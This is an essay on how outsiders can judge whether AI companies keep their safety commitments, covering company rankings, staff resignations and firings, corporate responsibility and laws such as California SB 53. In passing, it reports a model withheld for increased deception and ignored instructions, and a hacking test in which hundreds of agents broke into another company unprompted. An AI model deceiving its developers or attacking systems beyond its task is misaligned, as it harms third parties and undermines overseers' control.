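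The rankings depend on what the researchers chose to measure. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' study, which covered only the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which also covers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither ranking is wrong, but the first probably won't help someone who wants to know which company will produce useful safety research.

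The rankings would not have predicted who slowed down last summer either. Anthropic ranked above OpenAI in the index, but according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said in August that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the safeguards in its latest report were followed. That may have been correct, since the companies had different models and safeguards, and you can't tell from a grade for general carefulness whether a particular model is safe to train.

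A single grade also hides disagreements inside a company. The Future of Life Institute's experts saw a gap between how Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, talks about safety and how Google behaves in politics. The institute also found that six Anthropic employees, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but none of the companies' leaders had. It matters a good deal which of these people take part in decisions about releases, and the grade doesn't show this.

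## Judging decisions that outsiders cannot see

Three very different companies could earn the same grade. The leaders of a sincere company mean to keep its safety commitments even when doing so hurts the company. The leaders of an opportunistic company make the same commitments because they look good, and will drop them once they become too burdensome. A divided company has leaders of both kinds. While the commitments are easy to keep, all three companies will publish frameworks, test their models and sign pledges. In late September 2026, six companies signed a White House pledge that President Trump called "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Anthropic and xAI, which the Future of Life Institute had graded C+ and F, both signed.

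Even an expensive decision can be consistent with a sincere, an opportunistic or a divided company. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. A sincere company would hold back such a model. An opportunistic company might too, because the model also frequently ignored instructions, which customers dislike. In a divided company, the safety staff and the sales staff might both have wanted to cancel the release. Cancelling also probably cost OpenAI less than it seemed to, because the company had another new model, at a fifth of Astra's price, ready to release the next day.

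### What a kept commitment is worth

A kept commitment is evidence of a company's sincerity only to the extent that a sincere company was more likely to keep it than an opportunistic one. Suppose a sincere company keeps 95% of the commitments that are easy to keep, and an opportunistic company keeps 90%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each easy commitment kept then multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If an outsider starts at even odds and sees the company keep ten of them, the odds rise to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%.

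Suppose a sincere company keeps 80% of its hard commitments and an opportunistic company keeps 10%. Keeping one hard commitment multiplies the odds of sincerity by eight, which raises an outsider's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 89%. The company would have to keep 39 easy commitments to raise the estimate as much. If it breaks the hard commitment instead, the estimate falls to 18%, or to 28% if it had first kept ten easy ones, so a long record of keeping easy commitments does little to offset breaking a hard one.

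Ten easy commitments give outsiders ten separate pieces of evidence about a company only if the company decided on each one separately. If one compliance officer works through a checklist, the results mostly reflect a single decision to employ that officer. Outsiders also can't tell companies apart by a commitment that every company keeps, such as the White House commitment to report what models can do.

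People who agree about what a company did can still disagree about these figures. The same arithmetic applies to costly decisions a company never promised to make, such as Anthropic's delay of Mythos. Someone who thinks an opportunistic company would have had only a 10% chance of holding Mythos back should be impressed. Someone who thinks fear of lawsuits and new laws would have raised that chance to 60% should raise their confidence in the company only from 50% to 57%. Much of the argument over Amodei's list of costly choices is about which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

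### When the company may be divided

Suppose that in a divided company each camp is in control half the time, and decides as it would if it had the company to itself. The company then keeps 92.5% of its cheap commitments and 45% of its costly ones. An outsider who starts by thinking that all three kinds of company are equally likely should end up with these probabilities:

| Kind of company | At the start | After it keeps ten cheap commitments | After it keeps one costly commitment |
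|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 33% | 43% | 59% |
| Opportunistic | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| Divided | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Keeping a costly commitment nearly rules out that a company is opportunistic. But if the company could also be divided, the probability that it is sincere is 59% rather than 89%, and keeping the commitment doesn't change the probability that it is divided.

This matters for predicting whether the company will keep its next costly commitment. If the same people are still in control, the chance is 72%, the same as if the outsider had never considered that the company might be divided. If control changes at random between decisions, the chance is 63%. If a divided company's careful camp has since lost control, the chance is about 51%, and it would be lower still if the outsider also concluded from that defeat that the company had been divided all along.

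An outsider who suspects that a company is divided needs to know who controls it now, and past conduct is a poor guide to that. People inside the company know more, but somebody always selects what they tell the public, and they often don't speak for the company.

| Source | Who selects what outsiders see | Does it speak for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation statement | The person leaving, within confidentiality rules | No |
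| Serving employee's public comment | The employee, with an eye on the employer | Usually not |
| Employee letter | Those who word it and those who choose to sign | Only if the company signs too |
| Leak | The leaker, then the journalist | No |
| Risk Report | The company, which writes and redacts it | Yes |
| Outside review | The reviewer, within the access the company allows | No |

### People who leave

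Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

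Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Fortune (2026) argued that this protects him from the charge that he stood to make millions. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, so it's hard to see a financial motive.

The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right about Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He described people who see the danger clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are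 gambling with our lives*, Coxon didn't call either company's safety work fake. If Coxon is right, outsiders couldn't rely on Anthropic to stop even if it were entirely sincere about the danger.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI weeks later, was in a better position to judge his employer. In three and a half years there, he led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders use documents like these to grade OpenAI. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Anyone who has treated those reports as a sign that OpenAI is careful should probably now give them less weight.

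OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both within the previous two months. But this doesn't really answer Robinson, whose complaint was that the company trusts itself to solve problems as they arise. Cancelling Astra after it failed its tests is an example of that approach working. Robinson thinks that it will sometimes fail, and that the failures are getting bigger as models become more capable. (He had hired a public relations firm, which some people may hold against him, but the firm has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

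Some resignations are too vague to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026, the month the company dropped its pause commitment. He warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. "Our" could refer to Anthropic, his team or people in general.

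It would also be a mistake to judge a company's safety by counting resignations. People who leave contented don't usually write about it, so public resignations come from the most troubled employees. A company that hires many people who worry about AI should expect more of them to resign over it. xAI may hardly have a safety team, so a lack of resignations from it is no reason to think xAI is safer.

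### People who stay and agree

The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

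Marks wrote that he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. It is less clear whom Hubinger was speaking for, because he wrote "we" throughout and his own department is responsible for the missing plan. His admission is strong evidence that no such plan exists, since it embarrasses both him and his employer. His statement that Anthropic is trying its best is much weaker evidence, because a loyal employee would probably say so whether or not it was true.

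Critics suspect that such warnings are marketing, meant to make the products seem powerful and to invite regulation that favours the leading companies. Coxon said that executives instead play down in the press the fears they express in private. Axios thought the warnings were impossible to validate. Even if every executive at a company is privately terrified, outsiders still can't tell whether it will keep a commitment that puts it at a disadvantage, because a frightened leader who thinks a rival would do worse may be the least willing to stop.

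Staff members' freedom to speak is also evidence about a company. On 11 September, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI said that three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers believe this was a pretext. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that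 Balesni said he learned in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives.

OpenAI then said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, in a statement printed by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI didn't say what the breach was, and it could have stayed silent either to protect its employees' privacy or because it had no good answer. Both sides may also be honest. If executives encouraged these contacts while the security department's rules forbade some of them, the researchers could have followed the company's norms and still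 broken its policies.

Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI didn't comment. They may have been afraid, as the letter suggested, or they may have known something they couldn't repeat. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can check those assessors' access much more easily than OpenAI's reasons for the firings.

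### The employees' letter, donations and leaks

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI development. The number of signatures later reached 1,386. Wang guessed this was 8–10% of the staff of the leading companies, which implies roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. The fired researchers said nearly 400 signers worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

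Some of the other 90% surely disagreed, but others may have feared for their jobs, disliked the wording or never got round to signing, so we can't conclude that most of them disagreed. The letter shows that the worry is common, but not how common it is among the few people who decide when to release a model.

The same letter also means different things at different companies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic joined the petition, so the signers there agreed with their company. Altman endorsed a slowdown in September, so the letter was less of a revolt at OpenAI than it might have seemed. The clearest sign of a division is at Meta, where some employees signed although the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to keep going at full speed. None of this shows what any of these companies would do alone, because the signers were asking for government help.

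Some employees have donated money, which costs them more than signing a statement. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees gave over $215,000 to a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit) that supports tighter safety rules. The group exists partly to counter Leading the Future, a network to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million. In June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that employees who take part in politics "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

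It is also useful here to ask whether an executive had the authority to bind the company. Brockman may have had no authority to commit OpenAI to Leading the Future's positions, and nothing he gave came from OpenAI's accounts. But to most people, a company's president appears to speak for it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, who says that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. A reporter quoted in the same article says that a company can disown an executive's donations or claim credit for them, whichever is more convenient.

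OpenAI's June statement came at least partly out of a struggle inside the company, as the bargaining model would lead one to expect. Employees had pressed the company's head of global affairs about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, one of them told Transformer, which published *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. In October, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe the politics behind the scenes. An outsider who read only the June statement might have thought that the company had simply decided to clear up a misunderstanding.

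Leaks like these are the best public evidence of who is winning inside a company, but people leak to help their own side win. An employee who is proud of having beaten the president has a reason to tell a journalist, while a colleague who lost the next argument may keep quiet. Outsiders also often get only a description of a document, as with the Slack messages that Sutskever gave OpenAI's board before it fired Altman. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, thinks it's a shame that the public can't see them directly. Without them, outsiders can't check whether they support the accusations or whether Sutskever left out messages that helped Altman.

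### Silence under contract

Outsiders also draw conclusions from what former employees don't say. Until 2024, that was a mistake in OpenAI's case, because departing employees who refused to sign a lifetime agreement not to criticise the company stood to lose shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* says the practice went back to at least 2019. The public found out only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign and told a journalist about the terms.

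Some people leaving Anthropic also signed agreements not to disparage the company. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some agreements had been unclear on this point. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had very explicitly barred him from mentioning it.

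Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious safety problem. If there is one, each person who leaves knows about it and has a 50% chance of speaking up. If five people leave and none speaks up, the probability of a hidden problem falls to 3%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 5%, the same silence should lower it only to 44%.

Outsiders can make this correction only if they know about the agreement, and otherwise they will conclude that the company is almost certainly fine. Keeping the agreements secret therefore misled people judging the companies from outside more than a public ban on criticism would have.

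Dropping the agreements didn't end the problem, because companies still have legitimate secrets. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asking for a right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details, but their grievance was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The same limits may be one reason people who leave AI companies tend to publish opinions about the danger, which they can share safely, and few facts about particular decisions.

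### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain more facts and give the company's own account. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it decides pose significant extra risks. In each report, it has to estimate the overall risk and how much its own models add, and explain why it went ahead. Williams and Freund say no other frontier AI company explains such decisions in a structured way.

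A sincere company and an opportunistic one could write very similar reports while the risks are low. The reports would become more informative if Anthropic concluded that the risk was unacceptable and went ahead anyway, which the policy allows. Even before then, later events can contradict the argument in a report. If Anthropic wrote that an attack was implausible and the attack then happened, outsiders would know which judgement was wrong.

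However, Anthropic decides what to redact. An independent reviewer has to check a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could do the work of a large, top-tier research team in a field that matters to international security. Another outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but a company can follow every procedure and still make a reckless decision. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic is assessing itself for now, and that it could help to create such organisations, for example by committing to work with them.

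METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in gave outsiders a view of OpenAI that the company's own reports could not have given. METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying how its models had behaved. But METR's report relied on what OpenAI let it see, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

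What a review like this can reveal depends a good deal on who chooses the records. Suppose 5% of a company's safety decisions were bad. A reviewer who picks 50 at random has only about an 8% chance of missing every bad one. If the company picks the 50, the reviewer may see none, even if every record is genuine. The evaluators whom Amodei has invited into Anthropic, and those Altman promised in September, will be most useful if they can choose what to look at and whom to talk to. They will also need employees willing to talk to them, and OpenAI's employees have just seen what happened to METR's main contact.

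### The case for judging conduct alone

In its June statement, OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly. That standard is convenient for OpenAI, but there is a good case for judging a company's safety commitments by what it does, because the harm from its models depends on its actions, whatever its leaders feel. For example, a cynical company that always holds back dangerous models is safer than a sincere one that talks itself into releasing them.

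Outsiders are also bad at guessing motives. OpenAI's directors worked with Altman for years and still disagreed about whether to trust him, so a stranger reading his interviews is unlikely to do better. A claim about conduct, such as "Anthropic dropped its pause commitment", is easier to test than "Anthropic is untrustworthy" and gives the company a better idea of what to change. People can also compare the decision with what other companies did and argue about whether it was justified.

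Past conduct is weak evidence of how a company will make decisions it has never faced. Coxon accepted that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic but resigned because he expected it under more pressure, and those two positions are consistent. OpenAI has paused for weeks and Anthropic is delaying a training run by at least six weeks, but neither has had to stop for a year while a rival overtook it.

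Suppose a sincere company keeps 80% of its costly commitments but has only a 20% chance of keeping one that requires it to stop for a year, while an opportunistic company has a 1% chance of keeping that one. An outsider who considers only these two kinds of company, and has seen a company keep one ordinary costly commitment, can be 89% sure that it is sincere. But the chance that it would stop for a year is still only about 18%. Even if the outsider could read the leaders' minds and became certain that they were sincere, that chance would rise to just 20%. Raising it much further would require making it less costly for a sincere company to stop, for instance by making its rivals stop too.

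## Holding the company or its people responsible

Governments can also push companies to keep their commitments by punishing violations, but they have to decide whom to punish. If a company releases a model without the safeguards it announced, a prosecutor could charge the company, the executive who approved the release, or both. Some philosophers think it makes no sense to blame the company at all.

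### The case for blaming the company

Pettit defends blaming companies in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He argues that a corporation is a conversable agent, meaning that others can reason with it and rely on what it says about itself, and that we can fairly hold any conversable agent responsible for what it does.

To support the first premise, Pettit starts from the conditions for group agency and adds an account of what people do when they speak for themselves. Suppose a friend says she'll come to your party and then stays at home. If she was only reporting on her state of mind, as she might report on a stranger's, she can say that she misread her own intentions or that she changed her mind. If she was declaring an intention, she can't say she misread it, because she was making up her mind as she spoke. If she promised to come, she can't excuse herself by saying she changed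 her mind either. People give up these excuses because doing so makes their words more credible.

Companies make commitments through the people they authorise to speak for them. A finance director who signs a loan agreement is deciding for the company, not estimating what its shareholders and staff want, so the company can't get out of the loan by saying that she guessed wrong.

Pettit's three conditions for the second premise are that the agent faces a choice that matters, can judge its options by common standards, and can act on that judgement. A company deciding whether to sell toxic food seems to meet them all. Pettit imagines a company that denies this by announcing that it can't make moral judgements. He replies that the company would contradict itself, because it would need to understand right and wrong to say so. That doesn't seem to follow, since a simple computer program could print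 the same announcement without understanding anything.

A company might say instead that it knows what is right but can't get its employees to do it. Pettit has a better answer to this excuse, which he accepts once or twice but not in the longer run, because companies generally have the resources to set up proper supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI could perhaps say that it hadn't realised how much of its testing went unmonitored, but it couldn't use that excuse for a second break-in through the same gap.

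### The case for blaming only people

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. Roughly, he thought agents are responsible only for what they intend and bring about with their own bodies. A company has no body, so its employees type the commands that release a model, and any of them could refuse. On this view, people who say the company "intended" the release are speaking figuratively.

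The three officers deciding on a pause are a hard case for Velasquez. Under the premise-based procedure, the company pauses although two of them oppose it, so it is odd to say the officers intended to pause. He could answer that each officer intended to vote and to accept the result, and that there is nothing else to explain. That may account for everything the officers did, but a regulator still wouldn't know whom to ask for the reasons behind the pause, which is the sort of question Pettit cares about.

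Pettit also gives a practical reason to hold companies responsible. People who do damage on a company's behalf often have decent excuses, such as not knowing what their work would lead to, following an established practice, or fearing for their jobs. If we accept these excuses and also refuse to blame the company, nobody answers for the harm, and people can use companies to do profitable damage with little risk.

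Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that sometimes nobody is to blame for a bad outcome, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame that somebody has to take. They add that people who set up a company to escape responsibility are responsible for doing that.

Both replies seem right, but they don't cover a company that has simply grown too fast. Its staff may reach a point where none of them can see that a test is dangerous, without anyone having planned it that way. Penalising the company gives its directors and owners a reason to reorganise it. (That is an argument for the penalty, and someone could accept it while doubting that the company deserves blame.)

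Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that a company has an excuse for an act if the people who brought it about are to blame. But one party's guilt doesn't usually excuse another's, just as a getaway driver's guilt doesn't excuse the robber. Pettit thinks that a company and its employees can both be responsible, each for what they control: the company for procedures that made a failure likely, and the employees for going along when they could have refused. When OpenAI employees advised in June 2026 that a suspicious test didn't have to stop, they were responsible for that judgement, and OpenAI was responsible for leaving it to them. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the danger, both would have an excuse, and nobody might be to blame.

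Velasquez's side has a stronger argument against punishing only the company, though Pettit never proposed that. Executives may be glad to settle a case with the company's money if the settlement spares them an investigation. The shareholders then bear the loss, along with employees who may have opposed the decision that led to the case.

### One person in law

The law treats companies as persons, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Pettit recounts that in 1246 Pope Innocent IV described a corporate body, such as the University of Paris, as a *persona ficta*, or fabricated person. Theologians generally took this to mean a pretend person, while lawyers took it to mean a real person that human beings had made. Innocent insisted that nobody could excommunicate such a body because it had no soul, but lawyers argued that it could still face worldly penalties.

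Legal personality lets a company own property, sign contracts and stay bound by them when its shareholders and staff change. Velasquez can accept this, because legislatures can make almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand has done with a river.

Before a company can break a law, some rule has to count a human being's act as the company's own. American courts count a great deal. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1909, a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally looked for someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". In 1971 the supermarket chain Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price because the branch manager who had failed to check it was too junior. (Parliament has since widened the rule for some crimes.)

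Knowledge is harder to attribute, because different employees may each know only some of the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but it hadn't reported these. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank. The appeals court agreed with the judge's instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape the law by doing so.

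This collective knowledge doctrine remains disputed. The bank's crime also required wilfulness, and the court found separate evidence of it, including the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Some scholars therefore think the case was really about deliberate blindness. In 2010 another federal appeals court, hearing a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, refused to let the government prove a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from employees who might never have spoken to each other.

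Suppose an AI company's website says that its safeguards passed every test. An engineer knows that one test failed but has never read the website, and the press officer who wrote the page has never heard of the test. If a court combines what the two employees know, it will conclude that the company knew its statement was false; otherwise, it will conclude that the company made an honest mistake. Combining their knowledge seems fair when a company has a duty to bring the facts together, but the combined knowledge is poor evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

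### What the new laws do to voluntary commitments

Questions like this matter more now that some safety commitments have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. According to a California State Senate press release from Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, it "codifies these voluntary commitments".

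The company still decides most of what it commits to. It must describe how it sets danger thresholds and applies safeguards, but the law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. If it breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a company that carries on is much easier to fine if it wrote "we will pause" than if it wrote "we may consider pausing."

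Defenders of the approach accept that it is modest. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. SB 53 may also have passed because it was modest. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

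California's SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. Anthropic had also published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy.

The law does make it risky to publish a framework and then ignore it. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but doesn't specify whose good faith counts. The press officer who wrote that every test had been passed was sincere. But the attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable to publish the claim without asking the engineers, and wouldn't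 then have to prove what the company "knew".

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The State Senate's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, asks companies to describe their practices "in detail" and raises the maximum fine for repeated violations. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce those models' risks, whatever the developers' own policies promise. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework, explain any changes, and give regulators an unredacted copy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory that gutted its framework would still have to assess and reduce risks under the Act, so the European rules are harder to escape by rewriting a document.

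| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
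| After weakening a framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Send it to regulators within 5 working days and explain the changes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For some safety staff | None in the Act | Under a separate EU directive |

Lawmakers reduced the American fines before the laws took effect. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis, and New York's maximum fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 16 minutes, so fines of this size would give such a company almost no financial reason to keep a commitment. The damage to its reputation would probably matter more, since a court's finding would make a breach much harder to deny.

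SB 53 also protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR. Those communications probably fall outside this protection, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI.

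### No fines so far

No regulator is publicly known to have fined a company under these laws yet. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. A company that drafts its own rules can thus benefit from vague wording both when it makes a promise and when someone accuses it of breaking that promise.

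The break-in at Hugging Face showed another gap. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to Mission Local, yet a state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents were in a hacking test, though nobody had told them to attack another company. LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether California's law, New York's law or Illinois's similar act would require a report.

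OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and has since asked California to toughen the law it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, was still seeking voluntary commitments in September, when he and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on the companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

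Another weakness is that nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but they don't require companies to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that a later order from the governor raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies. The federal government could also obstruct state oversight. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

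### Can anyone enforce a founding promise?

None of these laws covers OpenAI's oldest commitment, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk, who had helped found and fund the company, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed that commitment for profit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder (2026).

The verdict against Musk is not evidence that OpenAI kept its founding promise, or that the promise was unenforceable, because the jurors decided only that he had sued too late. They took less than two hours to reach that finding after three weeks of evidence, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict form required them to stop there. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding on 20 May 2026. According to Mondaq's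 *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, and the court had not granted one by the time of that article. His competition claims continue, alongside court-ordered mediation.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, took billions from Microsoft, and became a public benefit corporation in 2025. Musk's main claim depended on whether the harm dated from before August 2021, three years before he sued. A plaintiff may have no real harm to point to at the first sign of change, but may miss the deadline to sue by waiting until the breach is obvious. A safety policy that a company loosens through a series of small changes would raise the same difficulty.

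The restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company, Microsoft with 27%, and employees and other investors with the remaining 47%. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors, so University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the Foundation controls the company "in form", while in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder. That may be too pessimistic, since the Foundation really can replace the directors, but it is unlikely to do so while the two boards have almost all the same members.

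OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware look like a better safeguard than a donor's lawsuit. They require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when dealing with safety and security. The attorneys general can act without having donated anything or relied on a promise. But they might choose not to act, and a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken its promise generally can't make them. Delaware law lets some shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose, but shareholders are the people most likely to gain from that neglect.

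### Duties on named officers

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their duties and fines on the developer. The RAISE Act makes each large developer name three contacts, who are responsible only for receiving inquiries. It also allows a company to argue that some other person was responsible for a disaster. Under the EU code, companies should assign responsibility for risk at different levels, though any fine falls on the company.

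Some laws hold executives personally responsible. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Under food law, executives can be convicted even if they didn't know about the violation. The president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees was convicted and fined $250 because there were rats in one of its warehouses, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to prevent the problem and had known of an earlier one.

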